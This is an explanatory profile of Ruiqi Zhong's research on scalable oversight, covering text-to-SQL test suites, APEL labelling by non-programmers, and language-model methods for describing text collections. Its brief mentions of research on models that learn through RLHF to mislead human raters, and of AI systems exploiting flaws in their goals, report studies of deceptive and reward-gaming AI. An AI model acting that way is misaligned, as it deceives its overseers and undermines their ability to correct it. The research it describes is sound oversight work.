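# Ruiqi Zhong's path from Berkeley language research to Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab

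## Education, employers and collaborators

Ruiqi Zhong is an AI researcher who works on language models. Zhong graduated from Columbia University in 2019 and received a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025. Zhong worked at the AI company Anthropic and had joined another, Thinking Machines Lab, by June 2026. Much of Zhong's research addresses the problem that people who must judge a model's output often lack the expertise or time to tell whether it is right. Zhong has studied this problem in database queries, descriptions of large text collections, and the answers and code that language models write.

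The difficulty matters because developers use human judgement to build these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that those people, or a second model that imitates them, would rate highly. Zhong illustrated this in the opening slides of a lecture, *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, with a model-written poem about the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. A human rater thinks the poem looks good and gives it ten out of ten. Most readers can judge a short poem fairly, but a rater may approve a long computer program that only looks right, and the training will then reward the model for writing programs that look right even if they are wrong.

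Scalable oversight is the study of methods that help people judge AI work too hard for them to judge unaided. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that standard methods such as RLHF assume people can more or less evaluate what a model does, while scalable oversight concerns models more capable than their supervisors, which the speaker expected in the near future. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who also use the name "amplified oversight", describe a problem that is already growing as AI systems take on more complex tasks. Zhong's papers fit the second description better, because a person who cannot read database code is already the weaker supervisor, even if the system that wrote the code is not very capable.

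### Columbia

Zhong began publishing as an undergraduate with the group of Kathleen McKeown, a Columbia computer scientist who works on natural language processing. The group and the social work scholar Desmond Patton were studying social media posts by gang-involved young people in cities such as Chicago. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that detects expressions of aggression and loss in these posts. The team looked for both because grief over a death sometimes turns into threats against a rival gang, and then into violence offline. Besides the post itself, the system used the user's recent tweets and exchanges with other users, which improved its results significantly.

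A year later Zhong led *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which examined the words that drove the best existing model's predictions of aggression in tweets. These were often words such as "a" or "on", which have nothing to do with aggression. Such a model could flag a young person who had no aggressive intentions, with potentially serious consequences. Domain experts therefore highlighted the words in the tweets that justified the label "aggression". The team used the highlights to measure how well founded a prediction was, separately from whether it was correct, and to build models with far less of this bias. They concluded that accuracy alone cannot guarantee a good system where the stakes are high. The study is small and its setting unusual, but Zhong returned to the same concern in later work on evaluation.

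### Berkeley

Zhong's two doctoral advisers, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, work in different areas. Klein works on statistical language processing. CITRIS's *Daniel Klein*, a profile from a University of California research institute, lists subjects including parsing (the grammatical analysis of sentences), machine translation, extracting information from text, and learning without labelled examples. Steinhardt works on making machine learning systems reliable, safe to deploy and aligned with what people intend, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. He is an associate professor of statistics and computer science at Berkeley and heads Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems.

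Zhong wrote most of his early Berkeley papers with Klein. Two from 2020 are about generating programs from ordinary language. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, written with Mitchell Stern and Klein, presents a method for turning line-by-line descriptions of a program into code that passes a set of tests. Each line has several plausible translations, so there are many possible programs, and in many of them the lines do not fit together. The method first searches for a scaffold, a rough outline of the program's structure, and then considers only programs that fit it. It beat the best earlier system by 10 percentage points when allowed 100 attempts per problem. On unseen problems, it needed 11 candidates to match the earlier system's result with 3,000. The other paper, written with Tao Yu and Klein, proposed a stricter way of scoring text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions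 in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases.

Zhong then turned to language models as general-purpose classifiers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could sort film reviews without any training examples. A user supplied the review, added the question "Does the user like this movie?", and checked whether the model's next word was "yes" or "no". But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, which does not always produce a good answer. In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained models directly to answer such questions. They gathered 43 existing datasets, wrote 441 descriptions of the labels in question form, and tested the models on tasks absent from the training. The models outperformed both a question-answering model of the same size and the previous best system for classification without examples.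 Increasing the model's size from 220 million to 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) improved the score by another 6.3%, and the researchers predicted that larger models would do better still.

They also concluded that testing a language model straight after its first training may underestimate what it can do. That conclusion has held up well, and further training on many tasks phrased as instructions is now a routine step in building language models. The paper's basic operation, asking a model a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, recurs in Zhong's later methods for describing text collections.

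Zhong and Steinhardt share one paper in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the main language-processing conferences. In that 2021 paper, they and their co-authors, Dhruba Ghosh and Klein, studied whether larger models are better on every individual example or only on average. The archive lists five papers that Zhong wrote with Klein, but it leaves out the machine learning conferences, so these counts understate Steinhardt's part. ML Anthology's page for Jacob Steinhardt, which lists papers from those conferences, includes the study of RLHF on which Zhong is second author and *Explaining Datasets in Words*, which Zhong led.

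### Collaborators

In this field, the first author of a paper has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last author is often the senior one. The ACL Anthology has twelve papers by Zhong, who is first author on six and second on four. Zhong is fourth of 23 authors on another. The remaining paper, from 2023, is about grouping texts according to a user's goal, and Zhong is last of its three authors, after Zihan Wang and Jingbo Shang. Other researchers led several of Zhong's studies that bear most directly on AI oversight.

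Yanda Chen first wrote with Zhong at Columbia, as second author of the 2019 paper. In 2022 Chen was first author and Zhong second on *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, which presented a way to adapt a model to a new task from a handful of examples. The method puts the instruction, the examples and the new case into a single text and trains a model, across many tasks, to predict the answer. On one collection of classification tasks, it beat MAML, an older technique that adjusts the model's parameters for each task, by 6 points on a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. It beat an untuned model given the same kind of prompt by 10 points.

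The result about stability may be more telling. An untuned model's performance depends heavily on which examples the user picks and their order. The training cut the variance from example order by a factor of six and the variance from example choice by a factor of two. Chen also led a 2024 paper, again with Zhong as second author, on whether a model's explanations of its answers help people predict what it will do in other cases.

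Charlie Snell and Jason Eisner worked with Zhong on *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2023), in which people who cannot code identify the right database query by judging sample results. Zhong led the paper, with Snell as second author and Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, as last author. Snell was also a doctoral student of Klein's, and BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research laboratory, included Snell in its annual showcase of graduates. Snell has since moved to studying different ways of using computing power on a language model. A model can reason at length about a single request, but that reasoning is not retained for the next one, whereas the model's original training leaves lasting knowledge. Snell wants to find methods that turn the results of such reasoning into lasting knowledge.

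Jiaxin Wen, then at Tsinghua University in Beijing, led two papers on people's difficulty in assessing what a model has written, with Zhong as second author. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues split a model's programs into simpler pieces so that people could repair the faulty ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and tested whether training on human ratings can make a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. Its nine authors include Steinhardt and two Anthropic researchers, Ethan Perez and Samuel R. Bowman.

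### Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab

Anthropic develops the Claude language models. The main public evidence of Zhong's connection with the company is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper with several dozen authors. It presents a filter against harmful requests, in which separate models screen what users ask and what the main model answers. The developers train these screening models on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Zhong's name is well down the author list, and authorship alone does not show what Zhong contributed. The filter guards against users who want harmful output, which is a fairly different problem from scalable oversight, where well-meaning users cannot assess the output they receive.

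Zhong later moved from Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab, according to a June 2026 profile that gives Zhong's title as "Member of Technical Staff at Thinking Machines" and lists Anthropic among former employers. That profile is the only source for the move, and Zhong's dates, team and duties at both companies do not appear to be public. The title is too general to show what Zhong works on, since new graduates in the BAIR showcase bound for OpenAI, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab all have it, whether they work on reasoning, coding agents or systems that combine text with images.

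Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By then the company had recruited about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. One co-founder, John Schulman, had also co-founded OpenAI and helped design ChatGPT. Thinking Machines Lab says it aims to make AI systems more widely understood, easier to customise and more generally capable.

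Thinking Machines Lab's May 2026 post *Interaction Models* sets out a more specific aim, to keep people involved while an AI system works. The company argues that AI companies have concentrated on models that work alone for long periods, although most users cannot specify everything they want in advance and get better results if they can clarify and correct along the way. It also argues that people drop out of the process because the interface gives them no way to take part. A conventional chat model takes in nothing new while it is writing its answer. The company's alternative processes sound, video and text in 200-millisecond slices, so it can listen and speak at once. It passes harder problems to a second model that works in the background while the conversation continues.

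Thinking Machines Lab says that the narrow channel between person and model also limits how much of the model's work people can understand, which matters for oversight. The published results mostly concern responsiveness, and they are good evidence that the model is responsive. On one test it took 0.40 seconds to respond, against 0.57 to 2.14 seconds for six rival systems. On a broader test of how it copes with interruptions and background speech, it scored 77.8, against 54.3 for the best rival, though that test uses recorded audio rather than live users. Testing whether people who work with the model notice more of its errors would require human participants, and the company's post reports no such experiment. The post credits the company as a whole rather than individual staff, so Zhong's part in the work, if any, is unknown.

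## Checking database queries without experts

Text-to-SQL systems let people search a database without knowing SQL. Zhong's lecture on scalable oversight uses the example question "How old is the youngest person from department A?" The correct query is `SELECT MIN(Age) FROM People WHERE Department = 'A'`, which returns the lowest age among people in department A. The user sees only the result, say 23. A query that left out the department would also return a plausible age, so the user would have no reason to suspect it.

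### Deciding whether a query is right

Researchers usually score a text-to-SQL system by comparing its queries with gold labels, which are queries that people who know SQL have written for the same questions. Two queries mean the same thing if they return the same result on every possible database, and no general procedure can decide whether they do. Comparing the text of the queries can reject a correct answer, because the same question can be answered in different ways. To find the latest date in a table, one query can sort the dates from newest to oldest and take the first, while another can use the maximum. Running both queries on a single database can miss an error. For example, "older than 34" and "34 or older" return the same list if nobody in the table is exactly 34.

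In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) proposed running both queries on a small set of databases chosen to expose such differences. Their program first makes variants of the gold query, which they call neighbours, by changing one detail at a time. It may replace a number, a piece of text, a comparison sign or a column name, or drop part of the query. Each gold query had 94 neighbours on average, most of which differed from it in meaning.

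The program then fills databases with random values that fit the column types and the links between tables. It also adds values from the gold query and close variants of them. If the query contains 34 and "Alice", the tables will probably include the age 35 and the name "aAlicegg". The program checks the databases one by one and keeps a database only if it distinguishes the gold query from a neighbour that none of those already kept could. From 1,000 random databases for each table structure, it kept an average of 42 per query. The 1,000 databases distinguished more than 99% of the neighbours from the gold query, and many of the rest meant the same as the gold query. The single database supplied with the benchmark failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours.

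That benchmark was Spider, introduced by Yu, Zhang and colleagues in *Spider* (2018) and annotated by 11 college students. Its official metric split the predicted and reference queries into clauses and checked whether the clauses matched. Zhong, Yu and Klein applied their test suites to 21 systems and treated the results as correct. By that standard, the official metric wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Checking queries by running them only on the original database wrongly accepted 6.5% on average and 11% on the hardest questions. The official metric underestimated one system's 61% accuracy by 8 percentage points and ranked five less accurate systems above it.

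The researchers also checked by hand 100 queries that the official metric rejected and their own accepted, and all 100 were correct. This is good evidence that their metric works on the queries that systems wrote in 2020, but the method cannot prove that two queries are equivalent, because a query could go wrong only in a case missing from the test databases. Zhong and colleagues warned that researchers would start optimising for the new metric, and recommended checking its reliability again later.

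The Spider team made test suite accuracy the official metric for Spider and two related benchmarks, SParC and CoSQL, on 15 November 2020, about a month after the paper appeared. Yu had led the work on Spider and also co-wrote the paper, which presumably helped get the metric adopted. On their code page, Zhong and colleagues refer users to the Spider team's repository for the official version.

Average scores can also hide errors when researchers compare models. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared different sizes of BERT, an early language model, example by example. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed about 8% of its answers, so a single comparison would mostly have measured chance. They therefore trained 50 versions of each size and estimated how often each size got each example right. The largest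 model was worse than the smallest on at least 1–4% of examples, depending on the task, although its overall accuracy was 2–10 percentage points higher. Some of these examples had wrong or doubtful labels, but many did not, and they found no pattern in the correctly labelled ones.

### Labels from people who cannot program

Test suites still require someone who knows SQL to write the gold query. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2023) presents APEL, a system designed to get correct queries from people who cannot read or write them. A language model proposes queries, and APEL then asks people what the answer should be on a tiny invented database.

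Showing people the queries would not work well, even with experts. One Spider question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible query finds the first names of cat owners, then those of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. The mistake is easy to miss in ten lines of SQL, and Zhong points out in the lecture that an expert wrote such a query. It becomes clear with a two-row table in which Alex Pan owns a cat and Alex Wei owns a dog. The query returns "Alex", although neither student has both pets.

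APEL begins with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The researchers gave Codex the structure of the database and a few worked examples, and had it write 4,000 queries for each question. They discarded queries that would not run, then used the software from the 2020 paper to merge those that returned identical results on 1,000 random databases. The 16 largest groups became the candidates, with higher starting probabilities for those Codex had produced more often.

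The system next needs a database on which the candidate queries return different results. It measures how useful a database is by its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the right query before the person answers, minus the uncertainty expected to remain afterwards. If the person never makes a mistake, this equals the entropy of the answer, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer.

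In the lecture's example, three candidate queries each have probability 1/3, and the database contains only Collin, aged 26, and Bob, aged 23, both in department A. Two candidates return 23 and the third returns 26. The expected information from an answer is −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or about 0.92 bits. An answer of 23 would rule out the third candidate but would not distinguish between the other two. Adding a person aged 20 in department B makes all three outputs different, which raises the expected information to log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits.

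| Candidate query | Output with Collin and Bob | Output with the 20-year-old added |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest person in the table | 23 | 20 |
| Youngest person in department A | 23 | 23 |
| Oldest person in department A | 26 | 26 |
| Expected information | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits |

The database must be small enough for a person to work out the answer by reading it, even though one with thousands of rows might separate the candidates just as well. APEL therefore generates many large databases, picks the most informative one and repeatedly removes a random 5% of its rows, trying to lose as little information as possible. The final database can have at most 30 rows. APEL also copies most values from the benchmark's real data, because people were confused when a table placed the United States in Asia.

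The person then sees the question, the small database and up to six possible answers, along with "none of the above". The system uses Bayes' rule to update each candidate's probability, multiplying it by the chance that the person would have given this response if that candidate were right, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The researchers initially assumed that people answer correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise choose at random. Suppose someone looks at the three-row table above and picks 23, with the three ages as the only options. The correct query's probability rises from 1/3 to 0.8, and the other two fall to 0.1 each.

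A mistaken answer lowers the right query's probability but doesn't eliminate the query, so later answers can raise its probability again. Each person answers up to three questions about a query, and the system stops early if one candidate's probability passes 0.9.

### What the study found

In a simulation with an annotator who made no mistakes, APEL chose the query in Spider's original labels 91% of the time, against 72% for Codex's top choice. It needed about ten rows of data per question in total. With Spider's own databases, which average more than 33,000 rows, the figure was only 86%, so using small databases sacrifices little or no accuracy if they are well chosen.

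For the main study, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who were not studying computer science and had never used SQL. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and worked on 240 Spider questions, and an average of 2.5 students answered each question. The databases they saw had about eight rows. Codex's first choice was correct for 59% of the questions. The query that APEL selected from the students' answers was correct for 75%, the same share as the original Spider labels.

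| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | Original labels | Right query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The improvement over Codex is large and statistically significant. Combining several people's answers matters a lot, since one randomly chosen student per question would have given 67%. The researchers also estimated each student's reliability without using the correct answers, based on how much the student agreed with the others and with Codex.

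The tie with the original labels is harder to interpret. Students using APEL did worse than the original annotators on easy questions and better on hard ones. The original annotators also had no model to propose queries, and the Spider team had preferred short, simple queries because the systems of 2018 could barely learn anything harder. That choice explains some of the "errors". For example, the original query for "Who is the youngest person?" returns one name even if two people share the lowest age.

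The new gold standard could also favour APEL somewhat. Two of the researchers made it by answering APEL's questions and discussing their disagreements, so they were more likely to find the mistakes that APEL is good at exposing. They corrected 61 of the 240 original labels, hence the 75% figure for those labels. However, they kept the original label whenever a question was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. The comparison with Codex is the more important result, and it does not depend on how good the original annotators were.

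### Sandwiching

It is hard to test whether a scalable oversight method helps people judge answers if nobody can tell which answers are right. Researchers can avoid this problem with sandwiching, in which they choose a task where experts know more than the AI system and the system knows more than non-experts. The non-experts use the system with the oversight method, and researchers use expert labels to measure how well they did. In Zhong's account, the method succeeds if the non-experts and the system together outperform either alone.

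The APEL study fits this design well. Codex alone reached 59%, and Codex and the students together reached 75% on labels checked by people who know SQL. The study did not measure the students without assistance, but people who have never used SQL would presumably have written almost no usable queries. The experts at the top of the sandwich are the researchers with their corrected labels, since the original annotators did no better than the students.

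APEL can only select from the queries the model proposes. The right query was among the 16 candidates for 88% of questions and for 69% of the hardest, so even perfect annotators could not have exceeded those figures. A better model raises this ceiling. The need for inputs small enough for a person to work out the right answer is harder to avoid. Some questions required students to add numbers such as 170115 and 50456, and others were vague, such as how many friends Kyle has when the table contains two Kyles. Some students found the work so boring that they would not do it again.

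APEL also checks only what a query returns, not how fast or readable the query is. The researchers did not test whether training a model on the new labels improves it, or whether the labels cost less than an expert's. They tried the approach on one other kind of program, regular expressions (patterns for matching text), but only with simulated annotators.

### Text-to-SQL in 2026

Codex is now outdated, and current systems can handle much harder questions than those in the original Spider. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2024) uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and some of its queries are over 100 lines long. When it came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10.1% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% on the original benchmark. By May 2026, the best system had scored 90.31% on Spider 2.0-Snow, one of its main versions.

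People score 92.96% on BIRD, another widely used benchmark. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest general-purpose models scored in the mid-80s in August 2026. The team worked with Thinking Machines Lab, though Zhong is not a named author. Their model, ReViSQL-K2.6, writes 16 queries for each question and uses one that gives the most common result. With this method, it exceeded the human score on an expert-corrected part of BIRD. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes ReViSQL as the first method with reported human-level accuracy.

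Better labels account for most of that gain. Zhu and colleagues audited about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 52.1% of the gold queries were wrong. The team reported in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) that training on the corrected examples improved the base model by 7.2% and 5.0% on two test sets. Training on the original set, which was 3.8 times as large, made the model worse by 7.0% and 5.0%.

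The questions used for testing have the same problem. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in 52.8% of a standard BIRD test set and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public gold queries. The Spider figure is for the August 2025 version, which the benchmark's maintainers have since updated. When the researchers corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one of the 16 systems they tested rose from seventh place to first. The 61 corrections in Zhong's study were an early sign of this wider problem.

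Researchers still check queries on small invented databases, but a language model can now take the student's place. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tests two checks. In the first, a separate model works out the answer from such a database and compares it with the query's output. The second translates the query back into ordinary language. These methods caught 64% of a leading system's errors, which the system could then decline to answer, but the other 36% would still reach the user looking like ordinary answers.

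## Describing large text collections in plain language

APEL works because a person can judge a database query from a table with a few rows. But finding out, for example, what kinds of requests a model handles badly, or how the data it receives in use differs from its training data, would mean reading thousands of texts, which would take a person far too long. In three papers from 2022 to 2024, Zhong developed methods in which language models look for a pattern in the texts, describe it in a short sentence and check that sentence against the texts.

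### Proposer and verifier

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set the task of finding a description that is true more often of texts in one collection, D₁, than of texts in another, D₀. For example, if D₁ contains the sentences that activate a particular neuron in a network and D₀ contains other sentences, the description might be "is military-related". To score a description, people compare random pairs of texts, one from each collection. The score is the share of pairs in which they judge that the description fits the D₁ text better.

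Nobody can try every possible description, and asking people to check each one is expensive. The researchers therefore used one model, the proposer, to suggest descriptions from a few examples, and another, the verifier, to check them against many examples.

The proposer was GPT-3, which could process only about 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers gave it five texts from each collection. They had it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which contains two claims. To keep only the first, "is more positive", the researchers blocked the word "group" and stopped the model at the first comma or full stop. Since five random texts may not show the difference well, they also trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and took some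 of the examples from the texts it classified most confidently. Repeating this with different examples gave 60 candidates.

The verifier, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, received one text from each collection and answered a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The researchers then swapped the two texts and asked again. A candidate scored 1 if the verifier answered yes only in the original order, 0 if it answered yes only after the swap, and ½ if the two answers were the same. This way, a verifier that always answers yes gives no candidate an advantage. The system averaged these scores over 400 random pairs and showed the user the five best candidates.

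Neither model had been trained for its role, so the researchers compiled 302 descriptions, such as "loves school" and "supports universal healthcare", and had GPT-3 write texts to fit them. Crowdworkers removed the texts that didn't fit, and the researchers trained both models on the rest.

The team tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the difference between the two classes. For each task, the team rated the top five descriptions from each version of the system without knowing which version had produced them, and scored each version by the best of its five.

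| System | Same meaning as a human description | Same or close meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 4 of 54 | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| The same, with the verifier | 11 | 17 (31%) |
| The same, with a trained proposer | 22 | 33 (61%) |
| Trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, with the verifier | 31 | 41 (76%) |

The 76% reflects a lenient standard that required only one good description in five and counted close matches. But the human descriptions were not always right either. Researchers had been using one dataset, SUBJ, to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which is what the dataset's creators had actually collected.

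On a dataset of spam messages, the system reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then ran ten of their own work messages with links through a classifier trained on that dataset. It labelled all ten as spam, and none after they removed the links. The test was tiny, but it shows that the description had identified something the classifier relied on. The verifier was poor at recognising links, so the finding came mostly from the proposer.

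### The case for oversight and an objection

In the April blog post *Early 2022 Paper Round-up*, Steinhardt (2022) presented the paper as work on AI alignment. AI systems often exploit flaws in the goals their developers set. Steinhardt argued that human supervision does not necessarily solve this, because people cannot easily understand the consequences of intervening in complex systems. AI could help people make better decisions by reading data they could not easily process and explaining it in a useful way.

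One commenter, who had written about the theory of related oversight methods, largely agreed. The commenter thought that a central challenge in alignment is that models learn things from large amounts of data that people don't know, and that comparing two text collections is a good small-scale version of this problem. The commenter also hoped that developers who train a classifier would one day get a plain-language rule with it, and a measure of how much of the classifier's performance people could match by following the rule.

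However, the commenter objected to the claim that the system summarises the differences between collections. The system finds a description that works well for identifying which collection a text came from, and that description may miss most of the other differences. Steinhardt replied that he agreed with almost everything in the comment.

The objection is correct, and it follows from how the system scores descriptions. Suppose one collection consists of English articles about sport and the other of French articles about art. "Is in English" scores a perfect 1 even though it doesn't describe the subject matter. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that one short sentence may not be enough and suggested that users read further down the list. That helps only if those descriptions cover other differences. A developer investigating a model's failures could easily get an accurate description of a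 trivial difference and never learn about the important one.

### Adding the user's goal

Letting users say which differences they care about can reduce this problem. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) paired the two collections with a written goal. A doctor might supply patients' accounts of taking two drugs and ask for a comparison of side effects. A useful answer would be that patients on drug A more often mention "feelings of paranoia".

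An answer now has to be both valid and relevant. Its validity is the share of texts in the first collection that fit the description, minus the share in the second. Its relevance depends on the user's goal. If someone wants to know how high-scoring essays differ from low-scoring ones in writing style, "achieves higher scores" is perfectly valid but irrelevant. The proposer therefore receives the goal along with the sample texts, and the verifier discards candidates that are not valid across the collections.

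To test this, the researchers generated SynD5, a set of 300 problems that each had one relevant difference and a more obvious but irrelevant one, much like the English and French articles above. The goal and the verifier both clearly helped. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system gave the right answer 15% of the time without the goal, 8% without the verifier, and 5% without either, but even with both it was right only 27% of the time.

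They also spent nine months collecting OpenD5, a set of 675 realistic problems with 4.4 million texts in total. The problems come from the social sciences (278), the humanities (169), machine learning (131), business (87) and health (10). Most have no known answer, so the team itself rated the suggestions, without knowing whether the proposer had been given the goal. They judged 79% of the suggestions fully relevant when it had, and 52% when it had not.

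The system produced 3,296 findings on OpenD5. Checking them all with crowdworkers was expensive, so the researchers selected 21 that looked promising and spent about $1,500 testing them. Thirteen passed, at a threshold where the researchers expected fewer than a tenth of accepted findings to be false. One finding was that passengers of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary complained about legroom more often than those of the main airline. Another, which a developer could act on, was that a model trained on image captions made more errors on informal language than a model trained on more varied text.

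Crowdworkers generally found smaller differences than the verifier estimated. The gap in legroom complaints was 16 percentage points by their count and 38 by the verifier's. The verifier's figure was higher for all five findings that the paper describes in detail, and more than double the crowdworkers' for four of them. The two sets of scores still ranked the findings similarly, with a correlation of 0.71, so the verifier is more useful for choosing what to check than for measuring the size of an effect.

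Zhong and colleagues also warned against inferring causes from the results. For example, women mentioned children or family more often than men did when describing happy moments, which could mean that family matters more to women's happiness or just that women mention other people more often in general. Some findings need an expert to judge, and the system sometimes repeated one finding in different words.

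### Building statistical models from descriptions

The 2023 system still evaluates each description separately. In *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024), Zhong, Wang and colleagues fit several descriptions together as parts of one statistical model. Zhong designed the method, designed and ran the experiments, and wrote the paper.

The building block is a predicate, a short statement that is true or false of a given text. "Is sports-related" has the value 1 for "I love soccer" and 0 for a recipe, and a language model decides which value applies. A list of predicates therefore turns each text *x* into a list of ones and zeros, φ(*x*). Each predicate also has a weight, and together they determine how probable each text is:

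*p*(*x*) ∝ exp(*w* · φ(*x*))

Here *w* · φ(*x*) is the sum of the weights of the predicates that are true of the text. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values need rescaling to add up to one across the collection.

In the paper's example, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. For a collection of four texts, one for each combination of having or lacking these properties, the exponentials of the texts' total weights add up to about 21.23. Dividing each text's exponential by that sum gives the text's probability.

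| Text | Sum of weights | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not English, about sport | 3 | 20.09 | 0.946 |
| Not English, about something else | 0 | 1 | 0.047 |
| English, about sport | −5 + 3 = −2 | 0.135 | 0.006 |
| English, about something else | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0003 |

The weights are easy to interpret. Being about sport makes a text about 20 times (e³) as probable in either language, and being in English makes it about 148 times less probable. Older methods describe a group of texts with hundreds of unlabelled numbers or a long list of weighted words, and someone has to work out what the texts have in common.

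The researchers built three kinds of model on this formula:

- **Clustering** divides a collection into groups, each defined by one predicate. The model gives equal probability to all the texts that fit the predicate. If 100 texts out of 1,000 discuss an election, each has a probability of 1/100 within that group, compared with 1/1,000 in the whole collection. A predicate that fits all 1,000 texts would bring no improvement, so the method favours predicates that pick out a substantial but distinct group. Texts that fit none of the predicates go into a background group.
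- **Time-series modelling** lets the weights change from one text to the next, with a penalty for sudden jumps. It can pick up gradual trends, such as a rise in searches about flu symptoms.
- **Classification** uses the ones and zeros to predict a label, such as which of two chatbots a user preferred. This is ordinary logistic regression, except that the method also has to find the features.

Finding the weights for a fixed set of predicates is fairly easy because a computer can adjust each number slightly and check whether the fit improves. Finding the predicates is harder because they are sentences, which can't be adjusted this way. The method therefore temporarily replaces each predicate with a list of numbers. A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a list of the same length that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding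 up the results gives a score to use instead of the predicate's 1 or 0.

The fitting then proceeds as follows:

1. The program starts with stand-ins copied from the embeddings of random texts, and alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the stand-ins.
2. For each stand-in, it sorts a sample of texts by score and asks a language model what kinds of text tend to come late in the list. Another model checks the suggested predicates on the texts, and the program keeps those whose ones and zeros best match the scores.
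3. It finds the predicate that contributes least to the fit, fits a new stand-in in its place and puts that into words. If none of the new predicates improves the fit, the old one stays. The researchers repeated this step ten times.

Step 2 uses the proposer and verifier again, but the proposer now describes a pattern that the numerical fitting has already found, instead of looking for one in a handful of texts.

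The team tested the clustering model on five datasets that people had already sorted by topic, using 2,048 texts from each. The F1 score in the table measures how well the groups match the original topics, with 1 being a perfect match. It falls if a group includes texts that don't belong or misses texts that do. GoalEx is the specialised clustering method that Zhong developed with Zihan Wang and Jingbo Shang in 2023.

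| Dataset | Topics | Asking a language model directly | New method | GoalEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| New York Times | 9 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| US bills | 21 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Wikipedia | 15 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The average fell to 0.56 without the stand-ins and to 0.53 without the repeated improvements in step 3, so both contribute. The lead over GoalEx is less convincing, since it comes entirely from the dataset of bills, and GoalEx is slightly ahead on the other four combined. But GoalEx can only cluster, while the new method also handles trends and classification. K-means, a standard clustering method that gives no descriptions, averaged 0.65, so the new method provides a readable description for each group with very little loss of accuracy.

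Zhong and colleagues then applied the method to records of how people use AI. They sorted ChatGPT requests into categories and compared the results with those of an older technique that lists each topic's most typical words. The older technique produced the topic "ar prompt description detailed", while the new method described the same kind of request as "requesting graphic design prompts". They also analysed users' preferences between Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, which had similar overall ratings at the time. Users preferred Llama for open-ended questions and Claude for technical questions and code, which agreed with a manual analysis by the people who ran the rating site.

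These examples only partly answer the 2022 objection. Several predicates can describe more of the differences than one can, but the method sometimes produced near-duplicates, and the user still has to choose the number of predicates. The method was also slow, needing about 100,000 language model calls to sort 1,024 conversations. The researchers judged whether the descriptions were useful by looking at them and did not test whether they helped people make better decisions. They advised against using the method outside research.

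### Explaining the models themselves

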